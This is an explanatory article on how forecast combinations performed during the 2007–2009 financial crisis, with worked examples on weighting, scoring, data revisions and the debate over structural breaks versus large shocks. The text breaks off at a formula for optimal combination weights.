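# Forecast combinations in the 2007–2009 financial crisis: how model averaging copes with structural breaks and shocks

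## What is a forecast combination, and how did forecasts fare in 2007–2009?

A forecast combination is one forecast made from several. A central bank may run a dozen models of next year's growth and average their forecasts instead of picking one. Economists have studied the practice since 1969, when Bates and Granger gave it a theory. The financial press regularly reports "consensus" forecasts, which are averages of what professional forecasters expect.

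The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was a hard test for forecast combinations. The crisis started in the US market for sub-prime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) and grew into the Great Recession. Few forecasters expected such a deep recession. Averaging forecasts should limit the error when one of them is wrong, but in 2008 nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction.

### Forecasts, weights and scores

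A point forecast is a single number, such as 2 per cent growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. A density forecast is a probability distribution over outcomes. The best-known examples are the Bank of England's "fan charts", in which the Bank expects growth to fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100.

To combine $N$ point forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the forecaster gives each a weight $w_i$ and adds them up:

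$$\hat{y} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_N f_N$$

The weights normally sum to one. Equal weights are each $1/N$, so forecasts of 1, 2 and 6 combine to 3. If the third forecast gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the result is 3.75.

Density forecasts combine in the same way, except that the linear pool averages probabilities. If one forecaster gives a recession a 10 per cent probability and another gives it 40 per cent, the probability in their equal-weights pool is 25 per cent. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* that the pool is generally wider than its members, because its variance includes the disagreement between them as well as the uncertainty in each. The pool can also have fatter tails than a normal distribution, even if every member is normal.

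The usual score for point forecasts is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 2.5, 2 and 1 per cent for three quarters, and the outcomes are 2, 1 and −3. The errors (forecast minus outcome) are 0.5, 1 and 4. Their squares are 0.25, 1 and 16, so the MSFE is 17.25/3 = 5.75. The last quarter accounts for 93 per cent of that, which shows why the MSFE of a sample that contains a crisis mostly reflects the errors made during the crisis.

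For density forecasts the usual score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what then happened. Take two forecasters who both expect growth of 2 per cent and both use a normal distribution, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 3:

| Outcome | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast | Equal-weights pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | −1.42 | −2.07 | −1.69 |
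| −3 per cent | −13.42 | −3.41 | −4.10 |

Higher scores are better. The narrow forecast scores 0.65 higher in the ordinary quarter but 10 lower in the bad one, so it takes more than fifteen ordinary quarters to make up for one bad quarter.

### Why combine

Forecasters use different information. One might follow credit markets and another factory orders. An outsider usually cannot obtain the information behind each forecast and merge it, so averaging the forecasts is the practical substitute.

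Models are also wrong in different ways. A model that overstates the effect of interest rates and one that leaves out house prices will often err in opposite directions, so averaging their forecasts cancels part of the error.

Finally, structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relations that generate the data, hurt some models more than others. A model estimated on forty years of data adapts to a break slowly, while one estimated on the last five years adapts faster but is noisier in quiet times. Nobody knows in advance when a break will come, so using both is a hedge. Aastveit and colleagues, drawing on a 2006 survey by Timmermann, say combinations succeed because individual forecasts suffer from misspecified models, poor estimation and unstable data. They also cite Clark and McCracken (2010), who found that combining real-time forecasts was an effective way to reduce the effects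 of instabilities in individual models.

This assumes that the forecasts' errors differ. Bates and Granger's argument for combining forecasts is like the argument for diversifying investments, and it has the same limit. Holding a range of shares protects an investor against bad news about one company much better than against a market crash, and combining forecasts likewise helps less when they all miss in the same direction.

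### The crisis in official figures

Average US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, the sharpest increase on record according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. The sub-prime market broke down in 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009. According to Rich's *The Great Recession*, GDP fell 4.3 per cent from peak to trough, which was then the largest fall since the Second World War. For most of the recession, forecasters had no official confirmation that it had begun, because the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, did not announce the December 2007 peak until December 2008 (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, 2008).

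Unemployment was 5.0 per cent in January 2008, 6.1 per cent that August and 7.4 per cent in December. It reached 10.1 per cent in October 2009 and was still 9.6 per cent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment in October 2010* (2010).

Inflation swung sharply in late 2008. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, first estimated that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.0 per cent in the third quarter and fell at a rate of 5.5 per cent in the fourth. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, only slowed from 2.4 to 0.6 per cent.

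Output growth is harder to establish because the official figure for the worst quarter was revised repeatedly. US quarterly growth is reported at an annual rate, the change that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so a rate of −8.5 per cent means that output fell about 2.2 per cent in the quarter. BEA's *Real GDP Declines 3.8 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009), published on 30 January, put growth for the fourth quarter of 2008 at −3.8 per cent. Four weeks later, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) put it at −6.2. Revisions at that stage average half a percentage point, so this one was nearly five times the average. BEA attributed it to new source data, with much weaker exports and inventory investment than the agency had assumed. The March figure, in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Final)* (2009), was −6.3. By December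 2025, the figure in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), from the St. Louis Fed's database, was −8.5.

### Real-time and revised data

Real-time data are the figures available when a forecast was made, before later revisions. Testing a forecasting method on revised data can make it look more accurate than it would have been at the time, because the test uses information that forecasters didn't have.

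In mid-February 2009, BEA's *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2009) still showed growth of +0.9 per cent for the first quarter of 2008 and −0.5 per cent for the third. The figures are now −1.7 and −2.1. A model run on today's data therefore uses figures that show a contraction in early 2008, when forecasters at the time saw slow growth. Methods that react quickly gain most from these revisions. A scheme that shifts weight towards pessimistic models after a bad quarter would do so sooner on revised data than it could have in 2008.

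The size of a forecast error also depends on which estimate of the outcome is used. In October 2007 the staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast growth of 2.6 per cent for 2008. Growth over the four quarters of 2008 was −0.8 per cent in the May 2009 issue of *U.S. Economic Statistics* (2009), a US Treasury data sheet, which makes the error 3.4 points. It was −1.9 per cent in the August issue of *U.S. Economic Statistics* (2009), which makes the error 4.5 points. The estimate was −3.3 per cent when Potter (2011) reviewed the bank's record in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, for an error of 5.9 points. Today's quarterly rates compound to roughly −2.6 per cent, for an error of about 5.2 points. Potter, who was at the New York Fed, suggests judging forecasts of real activity by unemployment instead, because that series hardly changes after publication. The staff did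 no better on that measure. Their April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points too low, although past errors implied a 70 per cent chance of being within 0.7 points.

### What the surveys predicted

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, is the standard record of private forecasts. The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession* reported the November 2008 round alongside the August one, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009) reported the February 2009 round. The SPF's headline numbers are medians rather than equal-weights averages, but this makes little difference here, since the mean forecasts from early December 2008 in the Chicago Fed's *Twenty-Second Annual Economic Outlook Symposium* (2008)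 are within 0.1 point of the SPF's November medians.

| US GDP growth, per cent at an annual rate | 2008 Q4 | 2009 Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| SPF median, August 2008 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| SPF median, November 2008 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Chicago Fed mean, December 2008 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| SPF median, February 2009 | – | −5.2 |
| First official estimate | −3.8 | −6.1 |
| Official estimate, August 2009 | −5.4 | −6.4 |
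| Official estimate, December 2025 | −8.5 | −4.5 |

In August, a month before Lehman's collapse, the typical forecaster expected slow growth in what became the worst quarter of the recession. That forecast was wrong on any version of the data. The November forecast for the same quarter is harder to judge. It was 0.9 points too high against the first estimate, a respectable result, but 5.6 points too high against today's figure. The squared errors are 0.8 and 31, so anyone who compares methods by MSFE over these quarters has to say which version of the data they used. For the first quarter of 2009, even the sign of the error depends on the version, because the February forecast of −5.2 was too optimistic against the first estimate but is too pessimistic against the current one.

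By February 2009 the panel had the path of output roughly right, including a return to growth in the third quarter (it forecast 1.0 per cent, and current data show 1.4), but its unemployment forecasts were much less accurate. The median forecast for unemployment in the last quarter of 2009 was 7.7 per cent in November 2008 and 8.9 per cent in February, and the outcome was about 10. Policymakers were no closer in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008), from late October, where the central range for unemployment in 2009 was 7.1 to 7.6 per cent, up from 5.3 to 5.8 in June. Errors in forecasting output and unemployment tend to occur together. McCracken (2009), in *How Accurate Are Forecasts in a Recession?*, found a correlation of roughly 80 per cent between the accuracy of the SPF's GDP forecasts and that of its unemployment forecasts.

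### What the central banks predicted

*Central Bank Macroeconomic Forecasting during the Global Financial Crisis* (Alessi, Ghysels and colleagues, 2014) provides the most detailed record of central-bank forecasts. The team, most of whom worked at central banks, had access to the time-stamped forecasts of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the New York Fed. Staff at both banks run many models and then apply judgement, and the ECB also aggregates forecasts for individual countries, so these forecasts are already informal combinations. The main comparison uses the forecasts that each bank made at the end of each year for the following year, from 2000 to 2012, split at the end of 2007.

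| MSFE, one year ahead | Before the crisis | From 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, ECB | 2.56 | 17.41 |
| GDP growth, New York Fed | 3.33 | 16.15 |
| Inflation with food and energy, ECB | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| Core inflation, New York Fed | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Inflation with food and energy, New York Fed | 2.83 | 4.84 |

For GDP, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) rose almost sevenfold at the ECB and fivefold at the New York Fed, while the average absolute error only about doubled at each. The MSFE rose more because it squares the errors, which gives extra weight to a few very large misses. The largest was 13.27 points at the ECB and 11.84 at the New York Fed. If the crisis sample is the twenty quarters from 2008 to 2012, the ECB's worst quarter alone accounts for about half of its crisis MSFE. On average, both banks' forecasts were too optimistic before and during the crisis.

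The New York Fed's record on inflation was steady only for core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices. Its errors also grew when those prices were included. The ECB's inflation target includes them, so its forecasts were exposed to them.

The ECB's crisis forecasts did not become much more accurate until the target year was nearly over. Its forecasts two years ahead had an MSFE of 17.93, hardly different from those one year ahead. Even for forecasts published in December of the target year, the MSFE rose from 1.10 to 5.74 in the crisis.

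Although the crisis began in housing, the New York Fed's forecast errors grew proportionally more for trade. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) for residential investment rose by a factor of 1.7, from an already very high level, while the MSFE rose more than fourfold for exports and more than fivefold for imports. Even a forecaster who understood the housing bust perfectly would also have needed to foresee the collapse of trade.

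Alessi and colleagues also tested whether financial data contained information that the banks had missed. They regressed the forecast errors on daily financial series such as interest rates, commodity prices and bond spreads, one series at a time, and averaged the results. For the ECB's GDP forecasts, these regressions explained between 30 and 49 per cent of the variation in the errors, depending on the horizon, well above what past errors explained. Alessi and colleagues conclude that such data could have improved the forecasts. That may be too generous, since the regressions cover the crisis itself, while a forecaster in early 2008 would have had to estimate the relationship from calm years.

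The New York Fed's staff also drew up distributions around their point forecast. Their probability of a recession fell, oddly, from 80 per cent in April 2008 to 46 per cent by early August, then rose to 97 per cent on 20 November, after Lehman Brothers failed. The larger problem was that they underestimated the recession's depth. Over its worst four quarters the economy shrank by about 5 per cent on the data then available, and the staff had given an outcome that bad a probability of less than 3 per cent in August and about 15 per cent in November. Alessi and colleagues still find that the bank recognised the danger sooner than even the most pessimistic members of the SPF panel. They base this on charts and report no log scores, so it is hard to tell how valuable the earlier warning was.

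### When all the members miss

A weighted average with no negative weights always lies between the lowest and highest of the forecasts it combines. At the end of 2008 SIFMA (2008), the trade association of US securities firms, surveyed its members on growth in the fourth quarter, and their forecasts ranged from −5.0 to −3.0 per cent. The first official estimate, −3.8, fell inside that range, but every later estimate in the table above falls below it. No average of those forecasts using such weights could have matched the later estimates.

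How much averaging helps in such a case follows from a short identity. For equal weights, with $\bar{f}$ the average forecast and $y$ the outcome:

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - \bar{f})^2$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose two forecasts are 1 and 3, so their average is 2. If the outcome is 2, the individual squared errors average 1 and the combined forecast has no error. If the outcome is −3, the individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the combined forecast has a squared error of 25. Averaging reduces the squared error by 1 in both cases, which is all of it in the first case but only 4 per cent in the second. The securities firms' forecasts lay within two points of each other, so averaging them could reduce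 the squared error by at most 1, while every firm's squared error was more than 12 when measured against today's figure.

In a reply to readers, Potter writes that the average forecast of business economists is at least as accurate over long periods as any individual's. He concedes that the Great Recession is the best example of the average not being the best forecast. His account of the New York Fed's own failure explains why forecasters made similar errors. The staff found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, and gave too little weight to the way financial trouble and a weak economy feed each other. Most other economists made the same mistakes, and the staff's forecasts tracked the private consensus closely. Potter names Nouriel Roubini as an analyst who gauged the danger far better than most professional forecasters.

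How much a dissenting forecaster helps depends on the kind of combination. Suppose nine forecasters predict growth of 2 per cent, a tenth predicts −3, and the tenth is right. The equal-weights average is 1.5, which is wrong by 4.5 points. Suppose instead that all ten issue densities centred on 2, nine of them narrow and one wide, as in the earlier example. At an outcome of −3, each narrow forecast scores −13.4, but the equal-weights pool scores −5.7 because the wide density allowed for such a bad outcome. A point average needs most of its members to be roughly right or their errors to cancel, whereas one cautious member can protect a density pool from a very bad score, provided that member has not already lost its weight during the calm years. Whether an average is robust when almost all its members fail together depends on whether anyone in the combination saw the danger, how much weight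 they carried when it came, and how fast the weights could move once the others had begun to fail.

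## Was the crisis a lasting change in the economy or a very large shock?

A large forecast error does not reveal its own cause. Four explanations are possible for the errors of 2008, and more than one can be true at once:

- The coefficients or the mean changed. A given fall in house prices might now cost more output, or growth might settle at a lower rate than before. This is a structural break.
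- The volatility changed. Disturbances became larger on average, but the best point forecast stayed the same. If the change lasts, this is a structural break too.
- One very large shock hit the economy and passed through relations that stayed as they were.
- The models left out a driver. The usual candidate is credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay compared with the government.

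### The four explanations in one equation

Suppose quarterly growth, at an annual rate, follows

$$y_t = 1.5 + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is a disturbance that averages zero. The mean is 3, because $1.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3$. The forecast for next quarter is 1.5 plus half of this quarter's growth.

Growth starts at 3 in both cases. In the shock case, the disturbance is −6 in the first quarter and zero afterwards. In the break case, the constant falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which lowers mean growth to 1, and there are no disturbances. The forecaster uses the old equation in both cases.

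| Quarter | Shock: forecast | Shock: outcome | Break: forecast | Break: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

The shock causes one miss of 6 points, after which the forecasts are right again. The break makes every forecast 1 point too high until the forecaster re-estimates the equation. The error is larger at longer horizons. Once growth has settled at 1, the old equation forecasts 2.9 for a year ahead. These persistent errors have little effect on the MSFE by comparison, because the single shock adds as much to the sum of squared errors as 36 quarters of the break.

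The shock also lowers the level of output permanently. Growth falls short of 3 per cent by 6 points in one quarter, 3 in the next, then 1.5 and so on. These shortfalls add up to 12 points at an annual rate, or about 3 per cent of output. So output could stay below its old trend even without a break, and its failure to return is not enough evidence of one.

Some breaks are hard to detect in calm times. Suppose the coefficient on past growth rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the constant falls from 1.5 to 0.6, which keeps the mean at 3. Forecasts from the old equation remain accurate while growth is near 3. But if a shock of −6 lowers growth from 3 to −3, the old equation predicts growth of 0 in the next quarter, while actual growth is −1.8, and the recovery is slower than expected.

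If only the volatility changes, with the standard deviation of $e_t$ rising from 1 to 3, the old equation still gives the best point forecast, but its density forecast is now too narrow. If the disturbances are normal, its log score is on average 2.9 points per quarter lower than that of a density forecast with the correct standard deviation.

Finally, whether something counts as a shock depends on the model. Suppose growth falls by 2 points for each 1-point rise in credit spreads in the previous quarter. While spreads are constant, a model that omits them forecasts as well as one that includes them. If spreads jump by 3 points, growth falls by 6 points in the next quarter. This fall is a shock in the model without spreads, but the model with spreads would have forecast it a quarter ahead.

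### The case for a large shock

Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, argue that the recession came from larger versions of familiar shocks. They used a dynamic factor model, which explains many series by a few hidden common movements called factors:

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t$$

Here $X_t$ contains 200 quarterly US series, $F_t$ contains six factors, and the loadings in $\Lambda$ measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The remainder, $e_t$, is specific to individual series.

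They estimated the loadings on data from 1959 to the third quarter of 2007 and then held them fixed. They checked how well these loadings would have predicted all 200 series up to mid-2011 for a forecaster in 2007 who knew the future values of the six factors. If the loadings had changed, or if the crisis had brought a seventh factor, the fit should have got worse.

| Share of variation explained | 1959 to 2007 Q3 | 2007 Q4 to 2011 Q2 |
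|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Employment | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Housing starts | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.44 | −1.51 |

The fit held up or improved for most series. The exception in the table is the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, whose prediction errors were larger than the movements in the rate itself. The model is linear and predicted negative interest rates, while the actual rate stopped near zero.

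Formal tests supported the same conclusion. With 1984–2007 as the comparison period, a test for a break in the loadings rejected stability for 12 per cent of the series, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Most of the rejections were in commodity prices, measures of money, and the split between short and long spells of unemployment. A second test found no evidence of a missing factor in the variation that the six factors left unexplained.

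The shocks were far larger than past experience would suggest. In the fourth quarter of 2008, the surprise was −10.3 standard deviations for the oil price, −8.3 for housing starts and +8.3 for the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. The standard deviation of four-quarter GDP growth rose from 1.6 percentage points in 1984–2004 to 2.8 in 2005–2011, slightly above its level before 1984.

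This is good evidence that the series moved together much as they had before. It is little evidence of whether anyone could have forecast the recession, since no forecaster in 2007 knew the future factors. The tests also have little power, as Stock and Watson acknowledge, because they use 15 quarters of data. In the example above, if a typical disturbance is 2 points, it takes 16 quarters for an average miss of 1 point to reach twice its standard error.

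The method also sets aside changes in the mean. Before estimation, Stock and Watson subtracted from each series a slow-moving average covering roughly 30 quarters on either side, so a lasting fall in growth would become part of the trend and could not appear as a break. They do find such a fall, but it was gradual and began long before the crisis. Trend GDP growth fell from 3.7 per cent a year in 1965 to 2.5 per cent in 2005. They attribute nearly all of the slow recovery in output to slower growth of the labour force. In the published discussion of the paper, William Brainard objected that removing the trend this way can wrongly count part of a large and persistent shock as a change in trend.

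Two published comments on Stock and Watson's paper dispute the conclusion more directly. Blinder doubted that surprises of more than five standard deviations were just unusually large errors, and leaned towards thinking something new had happened. Christopher Sims estimated a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts several variables from their own and each other's past values, on six monthly series up to September 2007. Its errors were large and kept changing sign from October 2008 to mid-2009, then returned to normal size. This looks more like a breakdown lasting several months, which quarterly data partly smooth away. Neither a single shock passing through stable relations nor a permanent break would produce that pattern.

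### The case for a missing driver

Sims's VAR also included the interest rate on three-month dollar deposits in London, which rises when banks distrust each other. With data up to September 2008, the model still underestimated the fall in output and employment, but by much less than it did without that rate.

Forecasters have difficulty knowing in advance which variable will matter. Ng and Wright (2013), in *Facts and Challenges from the Great Recession for Forecasting and Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that recessions with financial origins differ from those caused by oil prices or monetary policy, so predictors work in some periods and fail in others. They forecast GDP growth from its past values, with and without an interest-rate spread, and re-estimated the equations on rolling windows of 40 quarters.

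The term spread, the gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury rates, improved year-ahead forecasts around the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates to bring down inflation. Later it made forecasts considerably worse. A corporate credit spread reduced accuracy around 1990 but improved it in later years, especially at short horizons. It helped more when households and firms were deeper in debt.

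Even the model with credit spreads failed to predict how far output would fall in the autumn of 2008. Ng and Wright also used credit and term spreads to identify recessions as they happened. The credit-spread model signalled the Great Recession only in February 2009, two months after the NBER had announced it, and it missed the recession of 1990–91 entirely. The term-spread model missed every recession after the early 1980s. The models of 2007 should have included credit conditions, but adding the credit spread would have removed only part of the error.

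Ng and Wright also question how much the stability found by Stock and Watson proves. They simulated economies in which the effect of a shock depended on the state of the economy, and fitted ordinary linear VARs to the simulated data. The linear models reproduced the average response reasonably well, even though they omitted this dependence. Aggregate quarterly data may therefore look stable when the underlying relations are not.

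### The case for changed relations

Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues (2015), in *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable since the Crisis?*, reach a different conclusion with the kind of small VARs that forecasters commonly use. The four variables in their main model are GDP growth, unemployment, core inflation and the federal funds rate.

They first compared a version of the model whose coefficients could shift at the start of 2008 with one whose coefficients were fixed. The estimated probability of a shift was 100 per cent, whether the data began in 1961 or 1985, even though their starting assumption favoured no change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both versions assume constant volatility, so a few quarters of extreme errors can look like a change in coefficients. When they let both coefficients and volatility drift, they found a sharp rise in volatility and much less evidence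 that the coefficients changed after 2007.

Their second test is more persuasive. They estimated the VAR on data up to the end of 2007, gave it the actual path of GDP from 2008 to 2013, and had it forecast the other variables. This accounts for the size of the recession, so any remaining error should come from the relations between the variables or from some unusual shock. Unemployment rose far more than the model predicted and later fell far faster. Adding a credit spread did not correct these errors. Employment, by contrast, stayed roughly in line with GDP during the recovery. The same exercise for the 2001 recession gave fairly accurate unemployment forecasts, so the mismatch between unemployment and GDP was new.

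Aastveit and colleagues cannot say whether the cause was a change in the labour market or the effect of interest rates stuck near zero. The practical cost is clear from their forecasts of GDP growth, all made with data up to the end of 2011 but with coefficients from different periods:

| Period used for the coefficients | Forecast for 2012, per cent | Forecast for 2013, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–2008 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
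| 1961–2011 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1985–2011 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Actual growth | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Every forecast was too high, as in the break example. The model with pre-crisis coefficients forecast a recovery like those after earlier deep recessions.

But a run of bad shocks can produce the same pattern. Dominguez and Shapiro (2013), in *Forecasting the Recovery from the Great Recession*, compared revisions to GDP forecasts with a record of policy and financial news. They attribute part of the slow recovery to repeated shocks from Europe and to the political stalemate over the US budget. If they are right, some of the overprediction came from new events that a model with correct coefficients would have missed too.

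### Coefficients or volatility?

All three main studies find that disturbances became much larger. Ng and Wright estimated seven factors from 132 monthly series and found that the typical size of the common movements rose from 0.47 in 1984–2006 to 0.75 in 2007–2011. It had been 0.68 before 1984. The findings differ on coefficients, partly because researchers define their models differently.

In a factor model, only the product of the loading and the factor affects the data. Suppose a series has a loading of 2 on a factor with a standard deviation of 1, so its typical movement is 2. In the crisis, its typical movement rises to 6. A researcher who fixes the factor's standard deviation at 1 will conclude that the loading, which is a coefficient, tripled. One who fixes the loading at 2 will conclude that the factor became three times as volatile. Aastveit and colleagues use this point to explain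 why Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide (2014) found drastic changes in loadings where Stock and Watson found larger factors.

Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, propose a way to separate the two. They write the loadings after a break as

$$\Lambda_2 = \Lambda_1 Z + W$$

The matrix $Z$ stretches or rotates the old factors in the same way for every series, while $W$ contains changes that the old factors cannot explain. With one factor, if every series becomes three times as volatile, the change is in $Z$ and reflects the factor's volatility. If only some series react more strongly, $W$ is no longer zero and the loadings have changed. Koo and colleagues find both kinds of change around the Great Recession in 124 quarterly US series. A change in $Z$ does not always mean larger shocks, because a factor also becomes more volatile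 if its movements last longer.

Stock and Watson therefore disagree with Aastveit and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Stock and Watson assumed knowledge of six factors drawn from a wide range of detailed series, while Aastveit and colleagues assumed knowledge of GDP alone. Unemployment that looks abnormal given only GDP can look normal given the state of the whole economy. Both studies also found that interest rates departed from past patterns, and Stock and Watson's own tests flagged the rise in long-term unemployment. Most plausibly, very large shocks caused most of the collapse, and a few relations, mainly those involving unemployment and interest rates, changed during or after it.

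Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, extended their analysis to 2024 and found that a factor model estimated on earlier data failed completely when the pandemic hit in 2020, getting even the direction of many changes wrong. They needed one new shock to explain the episode, and conventional patterns returned by 2023. They still attribute 2007–09 to large conventional shocks, but they cite their 2012 result for this instead of testing it again. The pandemic result does show that their method can detect a new kind of shock when it is big enough. At the worst point of the financial crisis, the lowest 5 per cent of monthly series were at least 3.6 standard deviations below normal, compared with 62.7 in the pandemic.

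### What each answer implies for method

If coefficients or means have changed, old data are misleading and should get less weight. The forecaster can drop them or use a model with drifting coefficients. Aastveit and colleagues tested this on real-time data for the recovery, from mid-2009 to 2013. In the four-variable model, dropping the data from before 1985 reduced the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) for GDP growth by 27 per cent one quarter ahead and 37 per cent a year ahead. Unemployment forecasts one quarter ahead improved by only 5 per cent. In a model with 13 variables, dropping the same data made year-ahead GDP forecasts 12 per cent worse, probably because estimating so many coefficients requires a long sample.

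If only volatility has changed, the point forecast can stay the same, but the density forecast should become wider. If a driver is missing, the model needs new information, which need not be a credit spread. When Aastveit and colleagues gave the four-variable model the SPF's forecast for the current quarter, its year-ahead error for GDP fell by 24 per cent with no change to the coefficients.

The best response to a single shock is to leave the forecasting model unchanged. If the forecaster in the earlier example adjusts the constant by the average error of the last four quarters, the shock of −6 lowers the constant by 1.5 and makes each of the next four forecasts 1.5 points too low. Averaging over 80 quarters makes these errors much smaller, but two years after a structural break, this longer average has made only a tenth of the necessary adjustment.

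A forecaster who cannot tell a shock from a break can average forecasts from several window lengths. Aastveit and colleagues did this with windows of 8 to 30 years. During the recovery, the average reduced the one-quarter-ahead GDP forecast error by 19 per cent, while a 20-year window alone reduced it by 26 per cent. The comparison covers only 18 quarters, and nobody in 2009 knew that 20 years would be a good choice.

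## How do breaks and shocks make a combination fail?

A combination can fail in three ways when the economy changes suddenly. All its forecasts can miss in the same direction. Its weights can come from a period of stable economic relationships that has ended. And a few extreme quarters can dominate the data used to estimate the weights.

### Errors that all forecasts share

Suppose $N$ forecasts have errors that average zero. Each error has variance $s^2$, and the correlation between any two is $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the error variance of the equal-weights average:

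$$\frac{Ns^2 + N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

With ten forecasts and $s^2 = 1$, the variance of the average is 0.37 if $r$ is 0.3 and 0.91 if $r$ is 0.9. Adding more forecasts hardly helps when $r$ is 0.9, because the variance cannot fall below $rs^2$. The average of two forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.65, which is lower than that of the average of a thousand forecasts with a correlation of 0.9.

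A shock raises the correlation by making the shared part of the errors larger. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.3 and an individual part with variance 0.7, so $r$ is 0.3. In a crisis the variance of the shared part rises to 6.3 and the individual parts stay the same. This raises $s^2$ from 1 to 7, $r$ to 0.9, and the variance of the average from 0.37 to 6.37. Averaging still removes 0.63, but this is only 9 per cent of the error variance, down from 63 per cent before the crisis.

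Real forecast errors have a large shared part. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, found that participants in the ECB's survey of professional forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate euro-area growth together. In most cases a standard criterion selected a single common factor in their errors. Lee and Seregina attribute this to the forecasters' reliance on the same public information.

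Different weights may not help either. If the shared error affects every forecast equally, any weights that sum to one leave it unchanged. If it affects one forecast twice as much as another, weights of 2 on the less sensitive forecast and −1 on the other cancel it. But if the two forecasts' sensitivities then swap, the same weights produce three times the shared error.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the forecasts share. If the ten forecasts above are all biased upward by 4 points, each has an MSFE of 16 + 1 = 17 in calm conditions, and their average has an MSFE of 16.37. Hendry and Clements (2002) simulated a milder case in *Pooling of Forecasts*. They raised the mean of the target variable by 0.8 five periods before the forecast date, and estimated two incomplete models on 20 observations, most of them from before the break. Averaging the two forecasts lowered the MSFE from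 1.04 for the better model to 0.68. But both models forecast about 0.6 too low, and so did the average. If the break comes after the forecasts are published, Hendry and Clements expect all methods to fail, usually in the same direction, and averaging neither solves nor worsens the problem.

### Weights from a regime that has ended

If some forecasts are usually more accurate than others, it seems natural to give them more weight. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, did this for two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using past errors to set the weights. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the combination with the smallest error variance gives the first forecast a weight of

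$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

and the second a weight of $1 - w_1$. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the errors are uncorrelated, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is $0.64 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 4 = 0.8$, compared with 1.25 for equal weights.

If a break then reverses the two variances, the old weights give $0.64 \times 4 + 0.04 \times 1 = 2.6$, while equal weights still give 1.25. The estimated weights gained 0.45 per quarter over equal weights before the break and lose 1.35 after it, so each quarter with outdated weights cancels the gains of three earlier quarters.

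Correlated errors make this worse, because the formula then exploits small differences between the forecasts:

| Correlation of errors | Best weights in the old regime | Variance in the old regime | Variance after the reversal | Equal weights, either regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.80 | 5.80 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the estimated weights do even better in the old regime, where they reduce the variance by more than half compared with equal weights. After the reversal, they produce almost three times the variance that equal weights do.

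With many forecasts the weights are also hard to estimate. Clemen and Winkler (1986) set out the general formula, in which $\Sigma$ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and $u$ is a column of ones:

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}u}{u'\Sigma^{-1}u}$$

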